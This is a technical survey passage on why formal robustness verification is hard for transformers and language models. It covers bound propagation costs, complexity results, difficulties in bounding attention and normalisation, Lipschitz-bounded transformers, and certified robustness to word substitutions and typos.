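A large number of parameters doesn't by itself prevent verification, as LipNeXt shows. Ordinary bound propagation can also handle a billion weights if the network has a convenient shape. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN on a network with 4,096 input units, one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and a single output, about 1.07 billion weights in total. A single GPU computed the bounds for 2,048 inputs at once, using 27 gigabytes of memory.

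Interval bounds are cheap at any size. A verifier can store each range as a centre c and a half-width r. For a layer with weights W and constants b, the new centre and half-width are

W·c + b and |W|·r,

where |W| is W without its minus signs. Running the network takes one multiplication by W per layer, and the intervals take two, so they need about as much computation as two forward passes. Anyone who can run a language model can also afford interval bounds on it.

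These bounds would be sound but probably useless. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that the ranges widen by a roughly constant factor per layer, which depends on |W|, the matrix of the weights' absolute values. An example is a stack of ten layers that only compute weighted sums, each 4,096 values wide, with random weights of typical size 1/64, which keep a vector's length about the same from layer to layer. The absolute values of the 4,096 weights in each sum add up to about 51, so each layer makes the intervals about 51 times as wide. After ten layers, they are about 10^17 times as wide. The exact ranges are only about 51 times as wide, because the ten layers together amount to a single matrix with weights of the same typical size. The intervals are therefore too wide by a factor of about 2 × 10^15. Certified training can limit this growth, but ordinary training does not push a language model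 to limit it.

Linear bounds avoid most of this looseness by recording how each value depends on earlier ones, and these records take up a lot of memory. Suppose a language model represents each token by 4,096 numbers and reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Each layer then has 4,096,000 values. Self-attention, which mixes information between tokens, can make each of them depend on all 4,096,000 values of an earlier layer. One lower linear formula for every value in a layer therefore needs

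4,096,000 × 4,096,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10^13

coefficients. At four bytes each, they take up 67 terabytes, which would fill about 1,400 GPUs of the 48-gigabyte kind that Vorobyov and Ilyushin used. The upper formulas need the same amount again. In a model where each token depends only on itself and earlier tokens, about half of the coefficients are zero, but this doesn't change the picture much.

Convolutional image classifiers need far fewer coefficients in their early layers. In VGG-16, each of the 3.2 million first-layer neurons depends on only 27 values (3 by 3 pixels in three colours), so the layer needs about 87 million coefficients.

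A verifier for the language model could reduce the memory it needs by bounding 1,000 values at a time, which takes about 16 gigabytes, and repeating this 4,096 times. The computation would still take a long time, because the backward calculation for one value takes about as many operations as running the network up to that layer, and there are about 4 million values. A model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 1.4 × 10^13 operations to process 1,000 tokens, so a GPU that performs 10^14 operations per second would need about a week to compute the lower limits for the last layer alone. The model has dozens of layers, and any splitting into cases would add more time. The result would cover only one prompt and one perturbation set.

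Using more GPUs solves the memory problem only partly. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin split only the weights between two GPUs, the bounds stayed the same and peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks, but each GPU still had to hold its coefficients in full. Splitting the coefficients as well halved the memory, but required the interval limits that made the bounds useless for deeper networks.

The memory needed also depends on how much of the prompt can change. If the model reads from left to right and only the last token changes, all earlier positions keep their exact values. Each layer then has just 4,096 uncertain values, and a set of lower formulas has 17 million coefficients, which take up 67 megabytes, a million times less than before for the same model and prompt. Verifying VGG-16 similarly takes less memory when only one pixel changes.

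Huang and colleagues suggest verifying smaller language models, which developers can make by compressing large ones. One method they list, quantisation, stores each weight in fewer bits. This reduces memory use but does not change the number of values per layer, and so does not change the number of coefficients. Another method, distillation, trains a small network to imitate a large one. This reduces the number of values, but a proof about the small network does not guarantee anything about the large one.

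Size is therefore a real obstacle, but it mainly rules out tight bounds when many tokens in a long prompt can change.

### Computational hardness

NP-completeness is a precise result about ReLU networks, and its proof shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. A 3-SAT formula has variables that can be true or false, and a list of clauses that each name three variables or their opposites. A clause holds if at least one of its three parts is true, and the question is whether some choice of values makes every clause hold. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use this example:

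(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

They turn such a formula into a network with one hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Each clause becomes a ReLU that returns 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. For the three clauses above, these are

ReLU(1 − a − b − c), ReLU(a + c − b − 1) and ReLU(b − c − d).

The third, for instance, is 1 only when B is true and both C and D are false. These ReLUs give the right answer when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, so the network also has to discourage values in between. It does this with two more ReLUs per variable:

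ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½).

This sum is the distance of x from ½, which reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is 0 or 1. The network adds these distances for all variables and subtracts the clause penalties. With four variables, the output can reach 2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. Setting B and C to true and A and D to false gives 2, so the formula has a solution. Changing C to false makes the last clause fail, and the output drops to 1.

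Deciding whether the output can reach 2 is a robustness question. Let the margin be 2 minus the output, and let the perturbation set be all points within ℓ∞ distance ½ of the point where every input is ½. The margin is positive everywhere in this set exactly when the formula has no solution. A verifier that quickly decided every such question could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

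The example needs only 11 ReLUs, and in general a formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m. Sälzer and Lange show that verification remains NP-hard even if every weight and constant in the network is zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. They also found mistakes in the original 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues. One part of that construction was meant to accept only inputs close to 0 or 1, but it also accepted everything in between. The result still holds after the correction, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) now presents a proof that uses the corrected part.

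Sälzer and Lange also prove that verification takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many weights the network has. That limit also caps the number of on-off combinations of the ReLUs, and checking each combination only requires solving a linear program. The exponential growth therefore comes from the number of ReLUs rather than the number of parameters.

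NP-completeness describes the worst case, and it applies equally to the image classifiers that verifiers handle routinely. In the 2025 competition, three tools even solved all 100 logic puzzles encoded as neural networks. According to Kaulen and colleagues, these puzzles were random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Another tool, PyRAT, found a solution for all 50 formulas that had one but proved only 9 of the other 50 unsolvable. The benchmark shows that verifiers can solve many instances of an NP-complete problem within minutes, but not that they can handle the worst case, because formulas of this size are easy for dedicated logic solvers.

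Several verifiers can now decide every standard task on the small ACAS Xu networks within two minutes each. Exact Count, an exact method that Levy and colleagues tested, did not finish some ACAS Xu tasks within 24 hours, but it solves a harder problem. It calculates what share of the inputs violate a property, while a verifier only has to decide whether any do.

Stronger results exist for transformers, the type of network behind language models. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformer encoders, which read text and return a number but don't generate text. They ask whether any text makes a given encoder return 1. The answer would settle many verification questions, such as whether a spam filter ever accepts a message containing certain words.

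The problem is *undecidable* in general, meaning no program can answer it correctly for every encoder. Sälzer and colleagues prove this by building encoders that check solutions to a tiling puzzle known to be undecidable. The encoder problem remains undecidable even if the number of digits in the calculations grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. However, the proof relies on texts of unlimited length, and real language models have a maximum length.

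Limiting the length of the text makes the problem decidable, since a program could in principle try every text. Its difficulty depends on how its size is measured. If a limit of 1,000 tokens counts as size 1,000, the problem is NP-complete, like verifying ReLU networks. If the size is instead the number of digits in the limit, a seven-digit limit allows texts of millions of tokens, and the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so even checking a proposed solution can take exponential time.

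Sälzer and colleagues also consider encoders that accept texts of any length but store every number in a fixed number of bits, as real computers do. The problem is then decidable, but it is NEXPTIME-hard if the encoder can mark token positions in arbitrary ways. NEXPTIME-hard problems are proven to need more than polynomial time, which nobody has proved for NP-complete problems.

These results limit methods that are automatic, sound and complete for every encoder in the class. Sälzer and colleagues point out that the results do not rule out incomplete methods, which may return "unknown". The results also concern a search over all texts, while local robustness concerns only texts close to a given one. If each of ten words has eight possible replacements or spellings, there are about a billion variants, and a program could run the model on all of them.

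Undecidability hasn't prevented the verification of ordinary software. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide for every program whether it stops, and in 1949 he verified a routine for computing factorials. The hardness results rule out a verifier that works quickly on every network, but they don't explain why verifiers succeed on many image classifiers and not on language models.

### Access to the weights

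Bound propagation and exact encodings need a network's weights. Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't use these methods, so Levy and colleagues use sampling instead. For each sentence, they create up to 1,000 variants by replacing words with similar ones. They then use the model's confidence scores to estimate the probability that a variant changes the label. The estimate gives no guarantee about the variants they didn't try.

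The developer of a closed model has its weights, and Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that it could use verification internally to decide whether a version is fit for release. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, and Wadhwa and colleagues tested their verifier on five such models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. A user can confirm a developer's result for an open model by repeating the calculation, but outsiders have to trust the developer or an auditor with access if the model is closed.

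Secret weights also prevent outsiders from verifying commercial image-recognition services. The field's results come from networks that researchers trained themselves or downloaded. Lack of access can explain why outsiders couldn't verify a language model, but not why developers couldn't verify their own.

Black-box methods can sometimes give guarantees if some property of the network is known in advance. Huang and colleagues describe several such methods for vision networks, at least one of which requires the network to have a finite Lipschitz constant. If the constant is known, a single query can support a guarantee for every image within some radius of the one tested. Without a known constant, a query shows only what the model does on that one input.

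### The number of prompts

Agarwal and colleagues consider proving a property for every prompt up to a certain length. Any sound black-box verifier may need about as many queries as there are prompts. If the verifier has tried every prompt but one and found no violation, another model could give the same answers to all those prompts and violate the property on the remaining one. The verifier can't distinguish the two models, so it can't soundly declare the property proved.

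The number of possible inputs can't be what makes language models different, because every year verifiers prove robustness over sets of pictures that are also far too large to test one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens. The perturbation set of a single CIFAR-10 picture at ε = 8/255 contains up to about 10^3780 pictures, roughly the number of possible prompts of 756 tokens.

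Verifiers can do this because they use the network's weights to bound its output for the whole set of inputs at once. Whether a proof is possible depends on how well one bound can cover many inputs, which depends on how similarly the network processes them.

The same approach can work for text, because a language model first turns each token into an embedding. Suppose each embedding has just two numbers, and "good" is (0.2, 0.5), "fine" is (0.3, 0.4) and "great" is (0.1, 0.7). The smallest box that contains all three runs from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first number and from 0.4 to 0.7 in the second. A bound that holds for this box covers all three words. If ten words in a sentence have three options each, one calculation with ten boxes covers all 59,049 possible sentences.

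The boxes also contain points that don't correspond to any word, such as (0.3, 0.7). If the network gives a wrong answer only at such points, the bound fails even though every real sentence is safe. This problem gets worse as the boxes grow. A box that contains the embeddings of all 100,000 tokens would be so large that the bounds would probably be useless.

The set of all 20-token prompts therefore differs from a picture's perturbation set mainly in its variety. The prompts include recipes, lines of poetry and long strings of nonsense, while the 10^3780 pictures in the perturbation set all look almost the same. Nobody verifies an image classifier on all possible pictures either. The closest text equivalent of a perturbation set is a set of small changes to one prompt, such as replacing words with synonyms.

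The competition's safeNLP benchmark shows that verifiers can handle boxes of this kind for a small network. It turns each sentence into 30 numbers and draws a box around the reworded and misspelled versions of that sentence. The verifier must then decide whether a classifier with 128 ReLUs gives every point in the box the same label. In 2025, α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 tasks, with 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples. But the tools verify only the classifier, not the language model that turns sentences into numbers.

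Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that verification needs structured sets of inputs, such as all texts that follow a certain grammar. They propose replacing a transformer with a *weighted automaton*, a simple machine that moves between a limited number of states as it reads each token. A proof about the states can cover infinitely many texts. So far they have worked this out only for single-layer transformers. Building the automaton also brings back the counting problem, because their procedure runs the network on every combination of a short beginning and a short ending. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes about 10^10 runs if each part has at most one token, and 10^20 if each has at most two.

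## Attention and normalisation as obstacles to bounding

A typical image classifier consists mostly of weighted sums, which a verifier handles exactly, and ReLUs, each of which it can split into two linear cases. A transformer also contains self-attention and layer normalisation, which multiply and divide values that the verifier knows only as ranges. Linear bounds on these operations are looser, and splitting the ranges into smaller ones tightens the bounds but never makes them exact.

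### Self-attention

Self-attention lets each token collect information from other tokens. The network multiplies the current vector of every token i by three fixed matrices, which gives a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The score of token j for token i is

s_ij = (q_i · k_j)/√d,

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, and d is the number of entries. Softmax then turns the scores into weights:

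w_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_in)).

The output for token i is the weighted average of all the values:

w_i1·v_1 + … + w_in·v_n.

In "the soup was not good", for example, attention might give "not" a large weight when processing the token "good". A transformer layer runs several of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel and passes the result through a small ordinary network, often with ReLUs. Unlike the weights in a convolution, which are fixed after training, attention weights depend on the input, so changing one word changes both the values and the weights that combine them.

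### Products of uncertain numbers

Suppose x is an entry of a query, y is the matching entry of a key, and both lie between −1 and 1. The verifier needs a linear lower limit on xy. Neither x + 1 nor y + 1 can be negative, so (x + 1)(y + 1) ≥ 0, and multiplying this out gives

xy ≥ −x − y − 1.

Starting from (1 − x)(1 − y) ≥ 0 gives a second limit:

xy ≥ x + y − 1.

Each limit is exact on two edges of the square of possible inputs and loose at the corner where the other two edges meet. At x = y = 1 the product is 1, but the first limit allows values as low as −3.

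The largest error of such a limit is the width of x's range times the width of y's range, here 2 × 2 = 4. For a ReLU whose input range is centred on zero, the error of the upper line grows in proportion to the width of that range. Doubling the width of every range therefore doubles the ReLU's error but quadruples the product's. A score also sums d products, each with its own error.

If either factor in a product is known exactly, the product is linear and the verifier can represent it without approximation error. When only one word changes, most products in the first layer have a factor that is known exactly. In an encoder, though, every token's vector depends on the changed word after the first attention layer, so both factors are usually uncertain in later layers. Splitting helps less than it does with a ReLU, because halving both ranges leaves four smaller products that are still not linear,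 although each has only a quarter of the original maximum error.

### Softmax

Suppose a token attends to two tokens with equal scores, each uncertain by ±1. We can set both scores to 0, since only their difference matters. The first weight is

exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)).

Interval arithmetic bounds the top and bottom of this fraction separately and concludes that the weight lies between 0.07 and 3.69, although no weight can exceed 1. It goes wrong because s₁ appears twice. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(s₁) gives

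1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)).

The difference s₂ − s₁ lies between −2 and 2, so the weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88, which is its exact range.

Suppose attention assigns two weights, each between 0.12 and 0.88. The weights must sum to 1, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and so allows any sum from 0.24 to 1.76. If the values they multiply are 10 and 11, the true output lies between 10.12 and 10.88, but interval arithmetic gives 2.5 to 18.5. The next layer therefore receives a range 21 times as wide as the true one. The error depends on how large the values are, even when they are nearly equal and the weights hardly affect the output.

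Linear bounds keep track of the scores and avoid some of this, but they have to replace the exponential with straight lines. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the line through the curve's two end points as the upper bound and a tangent to the curve as the lower bound. The tangent has to stay above zero because the verifier later divides by a sum of exponentials, so it must touch the curve near the low end. For a score between −5 and 5, it touches the curve just below −4 and reaches only about 0.18 at a score of 5, where the exponential is 148.

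### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation rescales each token's vector. It replaces every entry x_i with

(x_i − μ)/σ,

where μ is the mean of the vector's entries and σ is their standard deviation, and then applies a fixed scale and shift. Subtracting the mean is linear and costs the verifier nothing. The division causes the trouble, because σ is the square root of an average of squares, and the linear lower limit on a square is 0 whenever the number being squared might be 0.

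For example, suppose a vector's four entries differ from their mean by 1, −1, 1 and −1, each uncertain by ±1. These ranges allow all four differences to be 0, which would make σ 0 too. Networks add a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.00001, the square root is at least about 0.0032. The first difference can be as large as 2, so the verifier's upper limit on the first normalised entry is about 630. But no entry of a normalised vector of length four can exceed √3, or about 1.73.

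Shi and colleagues measured the effect of layer normalisation on verifying a one-layer transformer that classifies Yelp reviews. They compared the distance their verifier could certify with the distance to the nearest replacement word that would change the label. With ordinary layer normalisation, the certified distance was about 0.1% of the distance to that word. When they kept the subtraction but dropped the division, it rose to 48%, while accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 91.5%. Part of the increase arose because the nearest label-changing word was 15 times closer without the division, but the certified distance itself also grew about 25-fold. Their main experiments all omit the division.

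### Verifiers for small transformers

Shi and colleagues built the first verifier for transformers by extending CROWN's linear bounds to attention. They had to deal with the number of dependencies as well as the looseness of the bounds. Every position depends on every other, so a purely backward calculation needs a table of coefficients for each pair of positions. Their verifier instead works forwards through the attention layers, writing each value directly in terms of the embeddings of the changed words, and backwards through the rest of the network. For a sentence of n tokens, this cuts the number of tables by a factor of about n.

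On reduced Yelp models with one input word allowed to change, a purely backward bounding method certified an average ℓ2 distance of 0.947 in 140 seconds. A method combining backward and forward bounding certified 0.946 in 26 seconds, and a purely forward method certified 0.599 in 12 seconds.

The main experiments used transformer encoders with one to three layers and four attention heads, trained from scratch to label a review as positive or negative rather than to generate text. The largest has roughly 1.6 million weights, not counting the word embeddings. The perturbation set allows the embedding of one word to move anywhere within a given distance while the other words stay fixed.

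The table gives average ℓ2 distances over ten sentences of up to 32 words from each of two datasets. SST is a collection of film reviews.

| Dataset and layers | Accuracy | Nearest word that changes the label | Certified by intervals | Certified by linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 91.5% | 1.005 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 |
| Yelp, 2 | 91.5% | 1.103 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 |
| Yelp, 3 | 91.6% | 1.090 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 |
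| SST, 1 | 83.2% | 0.658 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 |
| SST, 2 | 83.5% | 0.628 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 |
| SST, 3 | 83.9% | 0.590 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 |

Each extra layer makes the distance that interval bounds can certify several hundred to a thousand times smaller. Linear bounds certify much larger distances, but on Yelp these fall from 48% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word to 7% as the model grows to three layers. The distance to that word stays about the same, so most of the decline probably comes from looser bounds rather than a more fragile model. The comparison isn't exact, because an embedding that lies between words could change the label at a shorter distance. In a test with shorter sentences, letting two words change roughly halved the certified distances, for instance to 0.035 on the three-layer Yelp model.

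Even loose bounds carried some information about the sentences. In a one-layer model, the words with the smallest certified distances relative to embedding size were mostly ones like "terrible" and "great", while those with the largest were mostly full stops and "the". Shi and colleagues left out large pre-trained models such as the encoder BERT because the methods of the time couldn't bound them tightly.

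DeepT (Bonaert et al., 2021) uses *zonotopes*, which represent each uncertain value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns. For example, two values might be 5 + 2a and 3 − 2a, where a lies between −1 and 1. Their sum is exactly 8 because the unknown cancels, while adding their intervals would give a range of 4 to 12.

DeepT also required the softmax weights to sum to 1, which the 2020 verifier did not, as Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*. In the example with values 10 and 11, this constraint removes the whole error, because the second weight is 1 − w₁. The output is then 11 − w₁, which lies between 10.12 and 10.88.

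Wei and colleagues then tightened the bounds on each individual weight by allowing curves as well as straight lines. They derived two pairs of upper and lower curves. The first pair keeps the exponential and the division exact wherever that leaves a convex problem, and the second starts from the logarithm of the softmax. They proved that the first pair is at least as tight as the earlier linear bounds, and that the second upper curve is at least as tight as the first. They proved that the second lower curve is at least as tight as the first only for the case of two tokens.

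The example with two tokens shows how much room there was for improvement. When both scores are 0, the true weight is 0.5. Wei and colleagues' formulas give these limits at that point:

| Type of bound | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier linear bounds, best features combined | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Curves from the exponential and division | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Curves from the logarithm | 0.32 | 0.67 |

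The linear upper bound of 0.91 is even looser than the constant bound of 0.88. The curved bounds don't fit into the fast backward calculation, which passes only linear formulas from layer to layer. They need a convex optimisation solver, which is usually slower.

In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) went back to linear bounds and tightened the ones for products. Shi and colleagues had shown that the two lower limits on a product have the same average error, and had used the first one everywhere. But the better choice depends on what the network does with the product. Suppose a later step computes xy − x − y, with x and y between −1 and 1. The true minimum is −1, which the second limit gives exactly. The first gives −5, worse than the −3 from plain intervals.

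Using the larger of the two limits at every point would be best, but the result is not linear. Liu and colleagues observe that the larger of two numbers P₁ and P₂ is

P₁ + ReLU(P₂ − P₁).

A verifier already knows how to bound a ReLU from below, with a line of slope α between 0 and 1. Using that line here gives the mixture

(1 − α)·P₁ + α·P₂,

which is linear and sound for every allowed α. Their method, BuFFeT, can then adjust all these slopes by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for ordinary ReLUs. A faster version picks the slopes by a fixed rule.

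They tested both versions on encoders with one, two, three and six layers and on TinyBERT, a compressed four-layer version of BERT. Each of the ten models was tested on 140 tasks in which one word's embedding could move within an ℓ1 distance. With one layer, the new method certified about the same distances as the 2020 verifier. With six layers, the gradient version certified distances up to 3.6 times those of the 2020 verifier, and the fixed rule up to 1.8 times. On TinyBERT, the improvement reached about 2.7 times. These are the best cases, and the typical gain was smaller.

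The gradient version is also much slower, taking an average of 974 seconds to find the largest certifiable distance on the six-layer SST model, compared with 11 seconds for the 2020 verifier. The six-layer models have about 9 million weights, excluding embeddings, and their normalisation again leaves out the division. Liu and colleagues also describe an exact method that replaces softmax with sparsemax, a simpler function, and passes the problem to a quadratic programming solver, but this method handles only smaller models.

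### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. If attention is hard to bound, these networks should be hard to verify even though they are image classifiers. The annual verification competition includes a test of this. Ladner and colleagues describe its two vision transformers, which have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classify CIFAR-10 pictures. One has two layers and splits each picture into only four patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. The other has three layers and uses 16 patches per picture.

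The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had already simplified the networks to make them easier to verify. They cut the number of layers and attention heads and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear after training because it divides by a fixed number. The networks label 59.8% and 62.2% of the test pictures correctly.

Each task is to verify robustness at ε = 1/255, half the smallest radius commonly used for CIFAR-10. In 2025, α,β-CROWN still left 75 of the 200 tasks unsolved. The networks are probably robust on most of the pictures in these tasks, because the team had removed every picture on which an attack with 1,000 restarts found an adversarial example. The team had also removed the easy pictures, as it did for the competition's CIFAR-100 classifiers. The CIFAR-100 classifiers have no attention and at least 30 times as many parameters, yet α,β-CROWN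 left about as many of their tasks unsolved.

Verifiers can still handle attention in some cases. Kaulen and colleagues list vision transformers among the networks in the car-distance benchmark, where three tools solved every task. Only five inputs vary in that benchmark, each within a small range, so the ranges of the factors multiplied in attention probably stay narrow.

### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant would give a certificate without relaxing every operation. But Kim and colleagues showed in 2021 that ordinary dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues therefore had to change the attention operation in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025).

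A small case shows the problem. Let every token be a single number that serves as its own query, key and value, and take three tokens: t, A and −A. When t = 0, all scores are equal and the output for the first token is 0. When t rises slightly above 0, the weight shifts towards A, and the output rises at a rate of

(2A² + 1)/3.

For A = 10 the rate is 67, and for A = 100 it is 6,667. Since A has no upper limit, no constant bounds the rate for every A. The certified vision network LipNeXt avoids this problem by using fixed shifts instead of attention.

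Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if the size of its inputs is bounded. Newhouse and colleagues therefore limited how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector, which also bounds the network's activations. They divided the attention scores by d instead of √d and removed layer normalisation. They also replaced the residual connection x + g(x) with a weighted average of x and g(x), so that if g has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the constant of the average is at most 1.

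A three-layer transformer with about 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached a lower loss on Shakespeare's text than a published baseline, although that baseline may have been poorly tuned. The larger test used networks with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. The table shows how often they predicted the next token correctly.

| Largest stretch allowed per weight matrix | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Training tokens |
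|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |
| No limit (ordinary transformer) | none | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |

The network that matches the ordinary transformer needed four times as much training data and has a bound of 10²⁶⁴. If the most likely token scores 10 points above the second most likely, dividing that lead by the bound gives a safe radius of about 10⁻²⁶³. A 32-bit floating-point number can't represent any value between 0 and about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the certified region contains no embedding that the computer could store except the original one.

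A bound of 10 is weaker than it looks because Newhouse and colleagues measure distance by the root mean square of a vector's entries. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, an output change of size 1 on this measure could be a single score moving by about 224 points. The bound therefore allows one score to move by more than 2,000 points when an embedding moves by a distance of 1, and replacing one word with another can move an embedding by up to 2.

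The huge bounds come at least partly from the calculation, which multiplies the worst cases of successive layers. With a limit of 16 per matrix, two matrices in a row can contribute a factor of 256. Attention makes this worse because its constant depends on the maximum possible size of its inputs, which the calculation also allows to grow from layer to layer. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the network with the 10²⁶⁴ bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. Newhouse and colleagues infer that the network operates far from the assumed worst case and that their bound may be loose.

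Good predictions don't seem to require such an extreme constant either. A model has to react when "not" appears in a sentence, but it can do so by moving a few scores by tens of points. But small internal numbers don't prove the network is stable, because a tiny change in the input could still make its output jump between moderate values. Computing the exact constant is too hard for a network of this size, so the true sensitivity of the 10²⁶⁴ network is unknown.

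The accuracy at a bound of 10 is low because every matrix is limited to a stretch of 1, and a better calculation of the bound can't make that network more accurate. It could, however, give the 36.5% network a much smaller bound than 10¹¹⁰. Limiting the weights does seem to make networks more stable in practice. Newhouse and colleagues compared two small CIFAR-10 classifiers without attention, both about 45% accurate. The one with a bound of 15 kept its accuracy under stronger attacks than the one with a bound of 7,619.

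## What there is to prove about text

Even a verifier that could bound attention exactly would need a property to check. For image classifiers, local robustness at a small ε works reasonably well. Text has no equally natural property, so researchers have tried several substitutes.

### Why small changes suit images

Local robustness doesn't require defining what makes a picture a cat. A person labels one picture, and the verifier treats that label as correct for every picture nearby. This is usually safe, because changing each pixel by a few brightness steps almost never turns a cat into something else. An ℓ∞ perturbation set is also convenient to calculate with, because it is a box, which bound propagation needs as a starting point, and every point in the box is a possible picture.

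The label can still be wrong for some nearby pictures. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), examined counterexamples from α,β-CROWN and asked whether a person would call them errors. In one case, the verifier changed a handwritten 0 into an image that also looked like a 6, and the network labelled it 6. This violates local robustness, but a person could accept either label.

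Afzal and colleagues checked 695 counterexamples for one small MNIST network by hand, at ε = 0.03. They found the network's label acceptable in 79 of them, or 11% (the paper gives 12.9%). For a CIFAR-10 network at the same ε, they accepted the label in 35 of 615 counterexamples, or 6%.

They also tried a looser property that allows any label that at least three of nine other classifiers gave to the original picture. On the same MNIST network, the share of counterexamples with an acceptable label fell to 3%, and the verifier proved 307 of 993 tasks instead of 294. The strict property therefore makes networks look slightly less robust than they are, but it is still a fair approximation of what people want from an image classifier.

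### Lists of interchangeable words

Changing one letter can reverse a text's meaning, as when "now" becomes "not", and two sentences with no words in common can mean the same thing. The number of changed letters therefore doesn't show whether the right label has changed. Distances between word embeddings aren't reliable either, because opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences and often have similar embeddings.

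In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) gave each word a list of permitted replacements. By their definition, a text classifier is robust if it gives the correct label for every combination of replacements. They applied this to IMDB, a collection of film reviews to be labelled positive or negative. The median review has 10^31 combinations, about as many as 103 words with two versions each would produce, and the largest number for any review is 10^271.

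Interval bounds can cover all these combinations because each word varies independently. Suppose a toy classifier scores each word and calls a review positive if the scores add up to more than zero. "Great" scores 0.9 and its replacements "good" and "fine" score 0.6 and 0.4, while "film", "movie" and "picture" score 0.1, 0.2 and 0. The lowest total for "great film" and its variants is 0.4 + 0 = 0.4, so six look-ups are enough to show that all nine versions are classified as positive. For a review of 100 words with three options each, 300 look-ups would cover about 5 × 10^47 versions.

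Real classifiers use embeddings with hundreds of numbers, so Jia and colleagues computed the smallest box containing the embeddings of each word and its replacements. They then used interval arithmetic to pass the boxes through the network. This required new rules for some operations, such as softmax, where a word's weight is largest when its score is at its upper limit and all other scores are at their lower limits.

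They also trained the networks to keep these bounds tight, much as researchers do for images. An extra layer learned to move the embeddings so that a box fitted each group of replacements more closely. The table shows accuracy when an attacker chooses the replacements. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the classifier must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

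| Training | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 41% |
| With altered texts added to the training data | 35% | 71% |
| With interval bounds | 75% | 75% |

The gain is much larger on IMDB, where the texts are longer. On SNLI the attacker could change only the second sentence, and adding altered texts to the training data worked almost as well. The 75% figures are upper limits on the share of texts that are robust, because an attack can miss a harmful combination. Jia and colleagues also proved that a large fraction of the test texts are robust.

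Some properties should allow only a few changes, such as up to three typing errors. A box is too large for this because it includes changing every letter. Suppose a sentence has 26 letters and each error can lower a neuron's input by at most 0.1. The box allows the input to fall by 2.6, but three errors can lower it by at most 0.3.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, found a region that fits better. Let x be the list of embeddings for the original sentence, and let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the changes that three separate errors make to it. The sentence with all three errors is then

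x + d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = the average of x + 3d₁, x + 3d₂ and x + 3d₃.

The verifier therefore needs only the sentences with a single error. It triples each change from x and takes the smallest convex region that contains x and the resulting points. This region includes every sentence with up to three errors. The verifier bounds the first layer by running x and these points through it and recording the lowest and highest values. In the example, this gives exactly 0.3. Later layers use ordinary intervals.

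Huang and colleagues at DeepMind give the example of the sentence "you 've seen them a million times," which has 2,951 variants with up to three errors. This total matches allowing one wrong key for each of the sentence's 26 letters, since there are 26 ways to choose one letter, 325 to choose two and 2,600 to choose three.

A program can run a small classifier on all 2,951 variants, and repeating this for every test sentence's variants shows how many errors an attack misses. One network, which processed film reviews letter by letter and was trained on adversarial examples, had 74.9% accuracy under attack. When Huang and colleagues tried every variant, its accuracy was 25.8%.

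These networks were small even for their time. Huang and colleagues used shallow convolutional networks, and Jia and colleagues' networks included one that averages the embeddings of all words and passes the result through two layers. *SAFER* (2020) later used a version of randomized smoothing to certify BERT, a much larger encoder.

The certificates also depend on how the lists of replacement words are made, so two certificates for the same sentence can cover different variants. Jia and colleagues started with the eight nearest words in a set of embeddings adjusted to keep antonyms apart, then used a language model to remove replacements that made the sentence unnatural. *SAFER* accepted any word above a fixed similarity score.

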